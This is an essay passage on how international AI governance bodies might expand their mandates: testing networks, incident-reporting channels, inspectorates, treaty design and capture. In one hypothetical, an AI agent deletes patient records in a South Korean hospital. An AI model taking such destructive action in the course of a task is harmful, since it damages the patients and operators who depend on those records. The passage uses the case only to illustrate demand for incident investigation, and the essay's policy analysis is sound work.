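Many people would read a scientific panel's reports, but few would depend on them, since even ministries without their own experts could turn to another assessment. Readers would probably ask for more frequent reports on more subjects, and scientists from poorer countries would want money to take part. Governments can agree to such requests fairly easily. A panel is therefore more likely to take on new topics than to gain new powers, such as a right to demand data from developers. That right would be much harder to win because the readers who would benefit are scattered and the developers who would object are well organised.

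A testing network could create dependence if governments accepted one another's results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays the point that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country. A Brazilian regulator would then have to rely on an American or British report, and the developer could sell in Brazil without another round of tests. The regulator and the developer would both defend this arrangement. The regulator might next ask for a say in what the institutes test, but the developer would already have what it wanted. Belfield expects companies to support common standards because they don't want to give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information, but they would lose that motive once every government accepted the same version.

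Other supporters might also prefer the network to stay small. A central office with its own testers would compete with national institutes for staff and prestige, and an evaluator trained to run today's tests could lose work to one with different skills. A minister would find it harder to overrule these supporters than a hostile company, because they could oppose a wider mandate while still supporting the network. The most likely outcome is what Schmitter called encapsulation, in which members keep renewing the mandate with small changes.

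An incident-reporting channel is probably the most likely to gain a broader mandate because its users ask for more. Suppose a hospital in Chile receives a warning that an AI agent deleted patient records in South Korea, and finds the same fault in its own system. The hospital will want someone to investigate the cause, and then to check whether the developer has fixed the fault. Insurers would want the same information to set their premiums. Each new task is closely tied to the previous one, and many of the people asking for it work outside the AI industry.

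Developers will report failures more freely if nobody can use the reports against them. However, promising confidentiality may also keep the reporting channel from taking on investigations. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for a channel that stays narrow. Wasil describes an IAEA centre that shares information in an emergency and lets countries ask for help, but governments have never let the agency's inspectors enforce reactor safety.

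Another body might get the investigations anyway. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. Nobody has settled the details, and the General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on the subject for 15 December 2026 to build support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

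An inspectorate would depend least on its users. If countries could buy advanced chips only with its approval, data centre operators in those countries would need it, but they would ask for quicker certificates rather than more intrusive visits. Governments that suspected a rival would press for stronger powers, and so would the inspectors. Brundage thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would find the largest hundred much harder. He also thinks a dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though he isn't sure. If he is right, occasional visits would be of little use, and inspectors would soon ask for continuous monitoring.

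An inspectorate with more access might still not achieve much without powerful allies. Wasil explains that the IAEA can report a violation but can't punish it. Its reports on Iran led to sanctions and then to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later. Russia blocked stronger measures against Syria over chemical weapons. Brundage adds that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about it. Governments are less likely to create an inspectorate than any of the other three bodies, but if they did, a crisis could well give it more power.

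### Design choices that affect growth

Designers can make a body easier to expand by putting technical details in an annex that members can change without a new treaty, much as the ozone treaty lets its members tighten existing limits. For AI, the obvious detail is a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 5 developers train models above it, and another 40 train models with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would increase the number of developers under oversight from 5 to 45 without a new treaty.

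Review clauses also make growth easier, because supporters know when to organise and members have to respond. A lot depends on what happens if members can't agree. For example, in a 30-member body that decides by a two-thirds majority, or 20 votes, 11 opponents could close the body if its mandate lapses unless members renew it, but they would need 20 votes if the mandate continues unless members end it.

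An expiry date favors opponents, who only have to block renewal. Finke considers expiry dates simple to verify and familiar to governments, but warns that developers who expect limits to end could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. Everyone with an interest in the renewal would also know when to lobby. FATF nevertheless lasted through thirty years of temporary mandates, so a body with an expiry date can last when the important governments want it to continue.

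Paying for national offices is the most direct way to create a constituency. An AI body could fund a small unit in each poorer member's government to receive incident reports and arrange tests. Each unit's staff would have a career interest in the body's future. But India's ozone office showed that a junior unit may have little influence over its own government.

Explicit limits on a body's mandate make the body harder to expand but easier to found. A government that fears international licensing might join a testing body whose treaty rules out licensing. An easy exit has a similar effect. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw from an agreement limiting AI at four months' notice, so that they could respond if a country outside it began to catch up. That is shorter than the notice period in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements other researchers examined. Such short notice would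 reassure a nervous government, but it would also let a powerful member threaten to leave whenever the others proposed a wider mandate.

### Two plans for reaching inspections

Belfield dated his four-institution plan September 2024, although it came out in July 2025. His international AI agency would grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test the generation of models that includes GPT-5.
2. They build up their network and share information.
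3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies and states comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield expects the early structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes and harmonising standards. This is close to the constituency claim, and it is plausible for the first three phases, in which institutes want to compare methods and companies want to avoid repeating tests. Neither group has an obvious reason to want inspections. For the later phases, Belfield relies on economic pressure rather than voluntary support. Countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips, whose supply is controlled by a few countries.

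By December 2026, governments had carried out much of the first two phases. The summits were less helpful. Chesterman recalls that the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and that many participants thought it resembled a trade show. The United States kept its controls on advanced chips, but the Trump administration declined to enforce a broader AI export rule it had inherited. Washington still has the leverage Belfield's plan needs, but there is little sign that it would use that leverage to support an international agency.

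The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would give a network of safety institutes strong powers from the start. Developers training a model above a computing threshold would have to let the institutes test it at intervals. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China.

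The body would grow mainly through the threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. They know the technology, and annual treaty meetings might be too slow to revise it, but the institutes would also be deciding how much work they had. The power to pause would also rest on immature science. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the British institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe.

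They would build support before the treaty exists. They want companies to report incidents so that the public can see the danger, since people often respond only to harm that has already happened. The supporters would then be voters alarmed by the reports, most of whom would never deal with an institute. This seems to fit 2026 better than Belfield's hope that the early structures would create their own pressure, since incidents prompted most of that year's calls for stronger rules. But alarm can fade before governments finish negotiating.

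### Is users' demand a good reason to widen a mandate?

Users often know where a mandate falls short, and their demand shows that the body provides something they can't easily get elsewhere.

Users' demand for a broader mandate doesn't show that the body would be good at the new work. An excellent testing laboratory might be poor at investigating accidents. Users also rarely bear the full burden of what they ask for, so it helps to look at how much of it would fall on them. A demand for compulsory incident reports is more convincing if developers join insurers in making it, because developers would have to do the reporting. Praise from national offices deserves less weight if the body pays their salaries.

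Capture is a more serious worry in AI than in most fields. Chesterman complains that the book he is reviewing says too little about it, given how few companies control the computing power and the models. Keeping a body narrow arguably doesn't protect it, because a testing body that relies on developers' goodwill for access is easy to influence. A legal right of access and independent funding could make it harder to influence. But a captured body can do more damage when it has more power, for instance by setting standards that only the largest developers can afford to meet, so there is reason to secure its independence before enlarging its mandate.

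People other than developers might also capture an AI safety body. Finke suggests a temporary limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Companies would have a strong incentive to meet those conditions on paper. Finke also notes that others might work to keep the limit in place after AI had become safe. The organisation's staff could be among them, since their jobs might depend on the limit.

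One objection to expanding the body's mandate is that states that agreed to a small body should not end up in a large one. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* argues that a mandate is stronger and more legitimate if participating countries explicitly agree to it. A formal amendment meets this standard because each state consents again. An adjustment by majority vote meets it less fully, though the members did accept the voting procedure. New work that staff take on without a decision by governments meets it least.

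A country that depends on a body may formally consent to a wider mandate without being free to refuse it. If a country's hospitals run on chips that it can import only with an inspectorate's approval, its government can hardly refuse an amendment. The users who ask for a wider mandate may also come from a small part of the world. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none.

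Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe might find this debate beside the point. If inspections would prevent the catastrophe, governments should agree to them whether or not any auditor wants them. This is a strong argument, but under it the danger justifies the inspections, and the constituency matters only because it may help governments to act.

Announcing a plan to expand the body could keep out the states whose membership matters most. The September 2026 call asked UN members to consider a new institution. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which contains many promises but no plan for a new institution. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that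 countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The comparison fits the argument, but there are other explanations. France organised the Paris meeting, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. Libnanews notes that the French announcement of the declaration mentioned no timetable or penalties, which made it easy to sign.

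Hiding the plan would probably not help much, because American officials already warn of a drift towards global governance. The ozone treaty shows that governments will join an agreement that openly provides for its own expansion if they understand the procedure and find it acceptable. An AI treaty could list the powers that members might add later and require each country's legislature to approve any that went beyond technical changes. The United States could then join a testing body without accepting inspections, but it could also refuse them permanently.
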